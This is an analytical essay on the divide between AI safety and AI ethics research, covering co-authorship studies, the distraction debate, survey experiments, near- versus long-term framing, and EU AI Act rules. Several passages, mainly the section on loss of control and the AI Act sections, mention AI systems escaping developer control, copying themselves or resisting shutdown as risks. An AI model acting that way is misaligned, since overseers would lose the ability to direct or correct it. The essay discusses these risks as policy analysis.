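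The keywords also define safety broadly. They include "testing", "validation", "explainability" and "jailbreaking", and the language model's instructions give a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of safety research. People can do that work without having an opinion about superintelligence. The language model screened papers for relevance, but keyword counts still determined which camp each paper was assigned to. The study therefore measures a division between two styles of research on present systems at least as much as the disagreement over existential risk.

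The evidence on distance is weaker still.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethicists | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethicist is more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher within five steps than to reach another ethicist. Ethicists seem to have few connections in general. At seven steps, the difference between pairs from different camps and the average for pairs within the same camp is no longer statistically significant.

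The expected figure of 21.5% is puzzling too. Shuffling labels among the same authors does not change who is close to whom, so the result should be the average of the three figures in the five-step row, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. With the study's 1,233 exclusive safety authors and 1,003 exclusive ethicists, that average is about 18.6%. It would reach 21.5% only if safety researchers outnumbered ethicists by about five to one. Perhaps the shuffling also gave camp labels to mixed authors, who may be better connected. The observed 16.9% is only slightly below 18.6%.

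There is also little evidence that the links between the camps are unusually fragile. When the camp labels were shuffled, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the shortest routes, compared with 58.0% in the real network. Most of the dependence on a few people arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others, which would be true however the field was divided.

The two camps probably collaborate less than they would by chance, but the study exaggerates how much less. It also doesn't compare them with other pairs of specialities. Researchers on translation and on image recognition may co-author papers just as rarely, without any ill feeling. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people who never write together may still read and use each other's work.

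### The distraction argument at its strongest

The distraction argument starts from the fact that lawmakers' time, research money and public attention are limited, so it can hold even if existential risk is possible. Stories about extinction are more dramatic than stories about credit scores, and may get a larger share of these resources than the evidence for them justifies. People already lose jobs, loans or their liberty because of systems in use today, and we know what would help with some of these harms. If a legislature has time for one AI bill this year and spends most of its hearings on superintelligence, a person wrongly arrested because of a face recognition error must wait another year. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice".

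A 2023 essay in Noema strengthens the argument by suggesting that changing focus would do little harm. Its authors think AI is more likely to cause mass deaths through flawed systems that are not very intelligent, such as ones used to control nuclear weapons, and that work on present problems would also reduce longer-term risks. That would be a good reason to work on present problems first, at least where the remedies also work for more capable systems.

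Critics also make claims about who funds AI safety, where its ideas come from and who benefits from it. These claims could explain why a distraction would persist even if many people noticed it.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises a paper in which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise billionaires' role in funding the movements behind the pursuit of AGI. Bareis and colleagues similarly argue that alarming claims about AI bring the people who make them attention, political power and venture capital. If one side has much richer supporters, it can train more researchers and meet more politicians. But this does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. Baum points out that, for people concerned with the distant future, AI competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming more than with near-term AI. If a donor to AI safety would otherwise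 have funded asteroid detection, the donation does not reduce funding for research on fairness.

**Ideology.** Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them expect technology to transform humanity, and longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously. In the summary of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that those building it use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Torres thinks that safety researchers who now want to slow AI down will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they have solved alignment.

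An idea's origins are poor evidence of whether it is true. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, and AI ethicists rightly use their methods to measure bias. A movement's history may still explain what its members overlook, and Torres's prediction about the race is plausible for some of them. Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction and kept racing. He also objects that Gebru and Torres quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton ranking the threat from superintelligence above bias, but cut the end of his sentence, which said that bias needed urgent attention. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all.

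**Corporate interest.** *Nature*'s editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The argument has some merit, since a company that warns about its product's power is also advertising it. But companies can also benefit from playing down the danger. In a study of popular arguments against existential risk, Chomanski, Prunkl and several co-authors (2025) list Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, alongside Gebru among the people who call the risk a distraction. Meta had its own reasons to prefer less alarm about powerful AI.

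Writers can also easily put opponents in the same group. Bareis and colleagues write that the investor Marc Andreessen, through his ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Häggström lists Andreessen among the "accelerationists", who think the greatest danger is that excessive caution will slow AI down, and sees them as the natural opponents of both ethics and safety.

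*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a version of this argument about poorer countries. It warns that rich countries' fear of extinction may increase investment in a digital economy whose harms fall on the global South. Misinformation, for example, was already doing damage in Kenya before modern chatbots existed. This is a reason to ask who decides which risks come first, though human extinction would kill people in Kenya too.

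### Crowding out or spilling over?

Häggström points out that attention to AI safety could either hurt or help work on AI ethics. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on the social effects of AI, $20 million on safety and $80 million on ethics. If the total is fixed and safety's budget doubles, ethics loses $20 million. But if alarm about superintelligence raises the total to $150 million, safety could get $60 million and ethics $90 million. The share for ethics would fall from 80% to 60%, but the amount would rise by $10 million. Some disputes about distraction may arise because one side looks at shares of funding and the other at amounts.

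### Grunewald's indicators

Häggström cites Grunewald's study of what happened to AI ethics after existential risk became prominent in the spring of 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the safety side. He looked at policy, internet searches, social media followers, funding, and the parallel with environmentalism, where people also disagree about present and future harms.

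Most of what he found is evidence against the claim that AI safety distracts from AI ethics. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, privacy, fraud and job losses. Prominent AI ethicists gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. The clearest evidence for the claim was Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

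He estimated how search interest in other topics changed when search interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation). Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Copyright is an especially poor indicator because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

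None of this shows what would have happened without the letters. ChatGPT had made the public curious about everything to do with AI, so interest in ethics could have risen even if the letters held it back. Grunewald admits that his statistical model probably leaves out important causes. His data make a collapse of attention to ethics in 2023 very unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderate loss.

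### Experiments on public opinion

An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears about existential risk. Friedrich did this in a 2023 survey of students. The students he prompted to think about AI safety reported more support for solving AI ethics problems, and people who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other. He therefore called the two "memetic allies", meaning that attention to one idea helps the other to spread. However, he had only 82 participants, and if he divided them into two equal groups, the survey could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a study of attitudes. The correlation may also just reflect that some people worry more than others.

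The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

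As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows their effect on those ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
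|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | No figure | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | No figure | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | No figure | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction argument. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all were false, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The −0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). It might have been a real effect, but the larger third study found no sign of it.

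In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from research on political messages. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, people are not easily distracted from problems in their own lives.

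### What surveys cannot show about budgets and laws

Participants can give both kinds of harm high ratings, but a regulator has to divide its staff between them. If it has ten inspectors and assigns four to the most advanced models, only six are left for lending, hiring and policing, however concerned the public is about all of these. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but the main text of their article reports only ratings. It also leaves out the results on support for AI policies, which they measured in the second study.

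The participants were ordinary internet users who answered questions soon after reading five headlines. Years of warnings, or a private meeting between a minister and the head of an AI company, might have a different effect. The distraction argument is mainly about people more powerful than these participants. Experts and donors could influence a legislator even if voters' priorities never changed, and a young researcher might choose safety over ethics because it offered more jobs.

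The title of Hoes and Gilardi's article is therefore too strong if it refers to anything beyond public opinion. Hoes was more careful when she said, according to the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems. To test the rest of the argument, researchers could follow foundations, ministries and parliamentary committees over several years and record what each stopped doing when it took up existential risk.

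### Who tells whom to be quiet?

Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, although he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. From the safety side he found little more than an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and comparisons like Hinton's. In his experience, safety researchers almost never complain about ethicists' work, only about being told to stop talking about extinction. By his own account he is mostly on the safety side, and he did not count statements in a systematic sample.

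He may well be right about the pattern, but it does not mean that safety researchers are more tolerant. Most of them accept that biased AI exists, so they have no reason to want others to stop discussing it. Many ethicists doubt that existential risk is real, and people who think a danger is imaginary naturally want others to stop spending money on it. Safety researchers would presumably object too if governments funded protection against a danger they thought was imaginary.

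No critic seems to have replied directly to Häggström's essay, but critics had already made arguments that bear on it. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, wrote in 2023 that people who call hypothetical harms more important than existing ones divert resources and lawmakers' attention. If she is right, one community can draw support away from another without trying to silence it. Baum gives her some support when he says that futurists' outlook makes merely near-term issues seem trivial. Safety researchers, in turn, complain that ethicists' demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument.

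Häggström goes further and claims ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. He offers psychological explanations for the dismissal, which he labels speculation. For example, people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to make sense of a risk that would kill everyone. Such explanations have the same weakness as the TESCREAL critique, because they address why people hold a view and leave open whether it is correct.

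Some critics do give reasons. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases and narrowed 233 entries to 81 peer-reviewed papers mainly about existential risk from AI. They criticise these papers for treating AI as if it were human, for speculative calculations, and for saying little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. Several of the papers assume that dangerous machines would be conscious. These criticisms are fair, but showing that the papers are weak on average does not refute the strongest of them. The standard argument for existential risk also does not require consciousness, and much of the debate takes place in books and blogs that the review excluded.

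The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics need a much better case than this to dismiss the risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned them about the cold. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that even the record of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, is a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten everyone. Price is a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not neutral either.

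His principle is a good reason to keep investigating, but it is less help in deciding how much to spend. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the precautions may have delayed help for people with present problems. Price argues that we should work on both kinds of risk together, and that specialising in one is inefficient. That is sensible when the same research or rule serves both purposes, but it does not settle how to spend a budget that is too small for both.

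Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction diverts attention from the question of how large the risks are. If existential risk from AI is negligible, work on it is a waste even if it takes nothing from AI ethics. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a few decades, most people would accept some loss of attention to other problems to prevent it. Better evidence about distraction would still help people whose views fall between these, since they need to know how much their precautions would take away from other problems.

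## Is "near-term versus long-term" a sound distinction?

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up at least four different questions. Two researchers can agree about one of these and disagree about all the others. People who argue about whether one set of AI concerns distracts from the other usually use these labels, as if the two communities mainly disagreed about dates.

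### Four questions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone quote five works that use the labels, and show that a writer may define "near-term" by one standard and "long-term" by another. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced. He defined one by date and the other by how advanced AI is. A new problem caused in thirty years by a system like today's would fit neither definition.

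They separate four dimensions:

- Capability: is the concern about present AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Timing: is it about immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: is it about effects that people understand fairly well or about speculative ones?
- Extremity: is it about effects of every size or mainly about the largest?

Capability, timing, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. People may use "near-term" to mean either of the first two, while certainty and extremity, which don't depend on a date, are more often their reasons for choosing a subject. Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, for example, was about certainty. Open Philanthropy appealed to extremity when it said that, all else equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply.

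Confusing these questions can lead people to argue about the wrong one. Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and used it to argue that such AI was no threat to humanity. But Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom's case did not assume superhuman AI was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now, which a better survey of dates would not have settled.

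A "long-term" harm could be one that starts late or one that lasts. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, focus on impacts that last. They call an impact long-term if it affects the far future, which they take to begin perhaps a hundred years after someone decides to develop or use the system. An impact that starts this year can therefore be long-term.

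### Where four cases belong

The table places four cases on these dimensions, with timing split into start and duration. The entries are rough, and people who disagree about the risks would change some of them.

| Case | Capability | Start | Duration | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Present systems | Already | Years, or longer if disadvantage passes to children | High | Serious for the people rejected, but not a threat to humanity |
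| Surveillance that entrenches a government | Present systems | Already, in part | Possibly generations | High for the surveillance, low for its permanence | Very high if the regime is worldwide and permanent |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Present or somewhat better systems | Possibly within years | A few years, though the deaths are permanent | Low | Possibly hundreds of millions of deaths |
| Loss of control to a superintelligence | Far beyond present systems | Disputed | Possibly permanent | Low | Possibly extinction |

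The labels fit hiring software and loss of control fairly well, but not surveillance or the pandemic. Governments in every major region already use AI for surveillance, so it is a near-term issue in terms of capability. But a government that used it to stop every opposition movement before it started could stay in power for a very long time. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) points out that a stable, worldwide repressive regime would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

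The case for preparing for an AI-assisted pandemic is like the case for preparing for superintelligence, because both events are uncertain and could have enormous effects. Yet the pandemic sounds near-term, since it could start soon and end within a few years. It also doesn't require a superintelligence. Clarke and Whittlestone think faster progress in biotechnology could let people engineer dangerous pathogens with relatively little expertise and readily available materials.

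Sorting problems into near-term and long-term can leave some with no one working on them. Suppose a foundation has one programme for documented harms and another for superintelligence. A historian asks for money to study whether networks of police cameras could keep a government in power for a century. The first programme might reject the project as too speculative, and the second might reject it because cameras are ordinary technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone say they mostly study the long-term effects of current and slightly better systems because other researchers have neglected those effects.

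"Near-term" is a doubtful label even for hiring software. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) points out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. It adds that the term can belittle people who prioritize these problems by suggesting they are short-sighted.

### When "long-term" means within years

Häggström wants to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mainly because he thinks it "invites confusion" to call an event long-term if many leading experts think it may happen this decade. He notes that forecasters near San Francisco tend to give the shortest timelines.

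In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" in its list of AGI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records. These medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, under a definition that requires it to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

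Part of this gap comes from differing definitions, but the forecasters also disagree about what will happen. If "long-term" meant "more than ten years away", loss of control would be a long-term risk on some of these forecasts but not on others, and we would have to reconsider the label whenever the forecasts changed. Even someone who expects slow progress therefore has a good reason not to name a risk after its expected date.

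However, Häggström's objection concerns only timing. A program that scores job applications is still very different from a superintelligence, and separate terms for them are useful. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen keep the labels but, following Baum, define them by capability. Near-term AI, as they define it, already exists or has a clear path to deployment, while long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. These definitions are precise, but "present AI" and "human-level AI" would make the same distinction without suggesting a date.

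### From present harms to existential risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that present harms could affect existential risk. If so, separate labels are more of a problem. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but the countries involved might use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

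They think present AI can be a risk factor through its effects on power and information. If two nuclear powers race to develop AI, each may become more suspicious of the other, which raises the chance of a nuclear first strike. Each may also neglect safety precautions, and if the race continues until someone builds an AGI, that system could be poorly tested. Such a race can also take money and attention away from other dangers.

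The route through information begins with search engines and social media, which use AI to keep people's attention, often by showing them whatever makes them angry or confirms what they already believe. A more divided public may elect politicians who refuse to compromise, leaving the legislature unable to pass laws or do much about climate change. In a pandemic, people who had stopped trusting health officials might refuse to isolate or get vaccinated.

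Such effects could matter even if they were small. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and that tension over AI raises it to 0.55%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one nuclear war would rise from about 22% to 24%. Nobody would notice the difference in any single year, but it could outweigh all the other harm done by AI.

The evidence gets weaker further along these routes. Researchers have documented the spread of surveillance and the use of social media for disinformation, but nobody has measured how much either changes the chance of human extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their account as a hypothesis. They deliberately say little about AI's benefits, such as help in responding to these same dangers, and do not estimate the net effect. Their argument is a reason to study present systems as possible causes of existential risk, but it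 does not show that these systems have increased the overall risk.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or causes a decline from which humanity can't recover. The sudden takeover that many safety researchers fear is of this type. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

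The accumulative process has four stages. Something goes wrong in one place, the effects spread through connected systems, those systems make them worse, and eventually society passes a threshold where a small shock can cause drastic change. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fabricated videos have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared.

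A healthy society could probably cope with any one of these problems. After an ordinary blackout, for example, people follow official advice, shops accept cash, and engineers restore the power within days. The same blackout would do much more damage if most people assumed the official advice was fake, hardly anyone had cash, and attackers cut the power again every week.

Such a collapse does not require a superintelligence, because no system has to plan it, seek power or outwit anybody. Each system can be quite limited and do exactly what its user wants. The danger comes from the connections between systems and from people's declining ability to repair the damage. Somebody who thinks intelligent machines would never have hostile goals could therefore still believe in accumulative risk. Accumulative risk also casts doubt on a contrast Geoffrey Hinton drew in 2023 between his own worries about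 existential risk and Timnit Gebru's concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

One reason to doubt the accumulative account is that Ord would not accept it as a separate type of existential catastrophe. He defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are only "bad in sum". By his definition, the final collapse would be the catastrophe and the earlier harms would be risk factors. This disagreement is mostly about words, because reducing the earlier harms would make the collapse less likely whatever we called them.

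It is harder to show that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have rebuilt after wars, plagues and depressions, and Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries. For the catastrophe to be existential, recovery would have to fail everywhere, including in countries that used AI less or regulated it better. Close connections between economies make this conceivable, but the 2040 scenario is a thought experiment and not a forecast.

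Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds are. Until somebody can estimate them, we can't tell a bad decade from a step towards collapse. People could then describe almost any harm as a contribution to existential risk, which would make the term useless for setting priorities. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. Biased hiring is worth stopping whether or not it adds to existential risk.

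### What the two sides would have to agree on

If present harms can contribute to lasting catastrophes, the two communities have a reason to cooperate, even though they seldom write papers together. Proposals for cooperation differ in what people would have to agree on first. How much each kind of agreement would settle can be tested against a real conflict over priorities. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, for example, existential risk took up most of the round tables on risks. Adding another session on bias or privacy would have meant dropping one of these or lengthening the programme.

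Baum asks people to agree only that AI should benefit society. He would replace the division between presentists and futurists with one between "societalists", who accept this aim, and "intellectualists", who want to develop AI for its own sake. Societalists could make concern for society normal among AI researchers, work on technical problems that affect every kind of AI, and bring more technical experts into government. Baum advises them to emphasise near-term AI, because researchers and policymakers are more interested in it. He hopes the resulting habits will last until much more advanced AI arrives.

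Almost everyone at the summit would presumably have agreed that AI should benefit society, so this agreement would not have changed the programme. Baum expects societalists to keep disagreeing about which effects matter most, and to settle this by bargaining and compromise, as people do in ordinary politics. His tactical advice also suits the summit poorly, because this government seemed more interested in extreme risks than in everyday ones.

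People who agree that both near-term and long-term AI risks matter can still disagree about how much attention each should get. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, takes risks on every timescale seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and AGI receive. It concentrates its own work on the present and the near future.

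In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that people with near-term concerns and people with long-term concerns have good reasons to take each other's work seriously. Today's policies, research directions and collaborations could affect what happens when AI is much more capable, so people with long-term concerns should pay attention to them. People with near-term concerns could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

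The connection between near-term and long-term concerns would have been a good reason to invite both communities to every round table, but not to change the subjects. People who accept the connection can also draw opposite conclusions from it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* infers that existential risk need not be a global priority. A safety researcher could reply that some dangers of superintelligence have no counterpart in present systems, so solving present problems would not be enough.

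In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) want people to agree on a broader meaning of "AI safety". They worry that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who have other motives, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. To show how varied the field already is, they reviewed 383 papers selected from 2,783 search results. Of their eight types of risk, the most common was poor performance on noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, whose leading examples include work on systems that accept correction and on agents that modify their own code.

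This result depends partly on how the review selected papers. The search terms included words beginning with "robust", which would find many papers on ordinary reliability, though each paper also had to state a clear need for safe AI. As Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, the review mostly excluded preprints and online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review therefore shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it doesn't show how people who fear superintelligence spend their time.

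With a broader definition of AI safety, a session on faulty medical software would have belonged at an "AI Safety Summit" as much as one on loss of control, but the organisers would still have had to choose between them. Safety researchers might also worry that a government could fund better spam filters and report it as AI safety spending.

Another option is to copy the way large companies manage risk. Managers place each risk on a grid according to its likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. To use such a grid for AI, the two sides would have to agree on how to compare risks, but they would not have to agree on the results.

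The answers could differ widely. If one expert thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people and another thinks the chance is 0.01%, the first expects 800 million deaths on average and the second 800,000. Averaging these numbers would not have given the summit's organisers an objective way to divide the sessions, but the grid would at least have shown everyone that the argument was about a probability. The grid would be less useful to people who think that choosing which risks to put on it is already a political act. It also suits accumulative risk badly, because a government could reasonably tolerate each of ten small dangers without noticing their possible combined effect.

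Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask people to agree on a measure and set aside their reasons for supporting it. They take this idea, called an "incompletely theorized agreement", from constitutional law. It suits cases where people urgently need to act but can't expect to resolve their deeper disagreement soon. They say such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

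They suggest four areas for AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection against disinformation, and protection against hidden manipulation. On hidden manipulation, one side may worry about companies that exploit personal data and the other about a generation that uses technology to impose its values on all later ones, but both could support the same privacy law.

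Stix and Maas also argue from history that experts have more influence when they are united. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty, whereas nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result. But Stix and Maas chose only a few cases, and many other factors affected each outcome.

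Both communities at the summit might have supported a rule that outsiders must test powerful models before release, but they would probably have wanted different tests. An ethicist might want the results made public so that people could challenge a biased model, while a safety researcher might want to keep some secret because criminals could learn from them what the model could do. The rule would not settle whether a developer could release a model that passed every test for hacking but gave women worse medical advice than men.

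Stix and Maas recognise this weakness. They say that this kind of agreement is a stopgap and can break down unexpectedly, and that settling on one policy too early can end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. They think the worst result is an agreement so vague that nobody has to do anything. Stix was coordinating the European Union's expert group on AI while they wrote the paper. That group's footnote on long-term concerns was a compromise that people could accept whether or not they took AGI seriously.

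Prunkl and Whittlestone advise almost the opposite. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind their priorities and try to understand other people's. The two approaches are compatible if people first agree on a measure and then write down what each side expects from it. For the testing rule, they could record which failures should delay a release, who may see the results, and when they will review the rule. They might not agree on all of this, but they would discover their disagreements before a developer had a model waiting for approval.

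## Have laws and company policies since 2023 brought the two sets of concerns together?

Laws and company policies since 2023 have only partly brought the two sets of concerns together. The European Union's AI Act covers both discrimination and loss of control, mostly through separate sets of duties. American state laws and company safety frameworks more often cover only one. We can compare these texts by whether they cover harms from present systems, whether they cover loss of control, and what happens to a company that ignores them. Earlier guidelines such as UNESCO's had no penalties, but some of the newer texts carry heavy fines.

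### The AI Act's two sets of duties

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, about three years after the European Commission proposed it. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, bans the riskiest and sets strict requirements for those it calls "high-risk". *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) explains that general-purpose models are outside these levels and have their own rules. Such a model has no single use to classify, since it can write poems, screen job applicants and find flaws in software.

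According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the high-risk uses include some in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Act also lists programs that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the lending program at the imaginary bank. Providers of these systems must look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also design the systems so that people can overrule or stop them.

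The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. *Recital 110* (European Commission) includes among these risks problems of control and alignment, models that copy themselves, and weapons, but also bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. Under *Recital 114* (Mishcon de Reya), providers must evaluate such models, especially before first releasing them, and document their attempts to make the models misbehave.

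| | High-risk uses | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | What people use it for | How capable the model is |
| Main concerns | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Large-scale harms, including loss of control |
| Main enforcer | Mostly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| When enforcement starts | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2026 |
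| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The AI Act sets the same maximum fines for breaching either set of duties, so it treats a biased hiring program as seriously as an untested frontier model. But the two sets apply to different companies and mostly have different enforcers. Roytburg and Miller claim, without measuring it, that policy frameworks increasingly mirror the division between safety and ethics research. Their claim describes the structure of the AI Act fairly well.

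The Act's advisers are more mixed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns, chairs the Act's Scientific Panel. In November 2026, members of the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that leaders of the two bodies met that month to discuss how they could work together.

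### Loss of control and discrimination in the Code of Practice

The Act contains little detail on how a company should test a model for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides more. Independent experts drafted it over nine months with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

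The Code gives companies two ways to identify systemic risks. Its first appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, or "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- large-scale cyberattacks;
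- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also consider a broader range of risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which of them are systemic for their model. The examples include discrimination, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy and the environment. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to highly capable models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale.

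If thousands of employers used one model to sort job applications and it favoured men, the effect on the market could be significant, and the bias would certainly spread at scale. But the provider could argue that the risk is not specific to highly capable models, because much simpler programs have discriminated against women for years. If the AI Office accepted this, the provider would not have to assess the bias any further under the Code. The provider could not use such an argument to avoid assessing loss of control, even if it thought the danger was imaginary.

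The second draft of the Code had a separate tier of "additional risks for consideration", which included fundamental rights, and critics objected that this made large-scale discrimination an optional concern. The final text removed the tier but kept much of its practical effect, so Torchio and Goodgeri are only half right when they say that the final Code does not distinguish between systemic risks. The appendix, to which they want discrimination added, already mentions it twice, as an example of a risk and as a tendency that models may have, but does not list it among the four risks that companies must always assess.

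This arrangement has a reasonable defence. The Act deals with discrimination mainly through its rules on high-risk uses, because bias in hiring is easier to find and correct where the hiring happens. Loss of control can't be tied to a particular use in the same way, because a model could escape its developer's control before anyone had put it to use. If both sets of rules were in force, a biased hiring tool would fall under the rules on high-risk uses even when it did not fall under the other set.

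The Code also connects the two sets of concerns in places. Its description of harmful manipulation includes exploiting people because of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion. The Code also lists disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values. An ethicist and a safety researcher could both use that definition, although they might test for different things.

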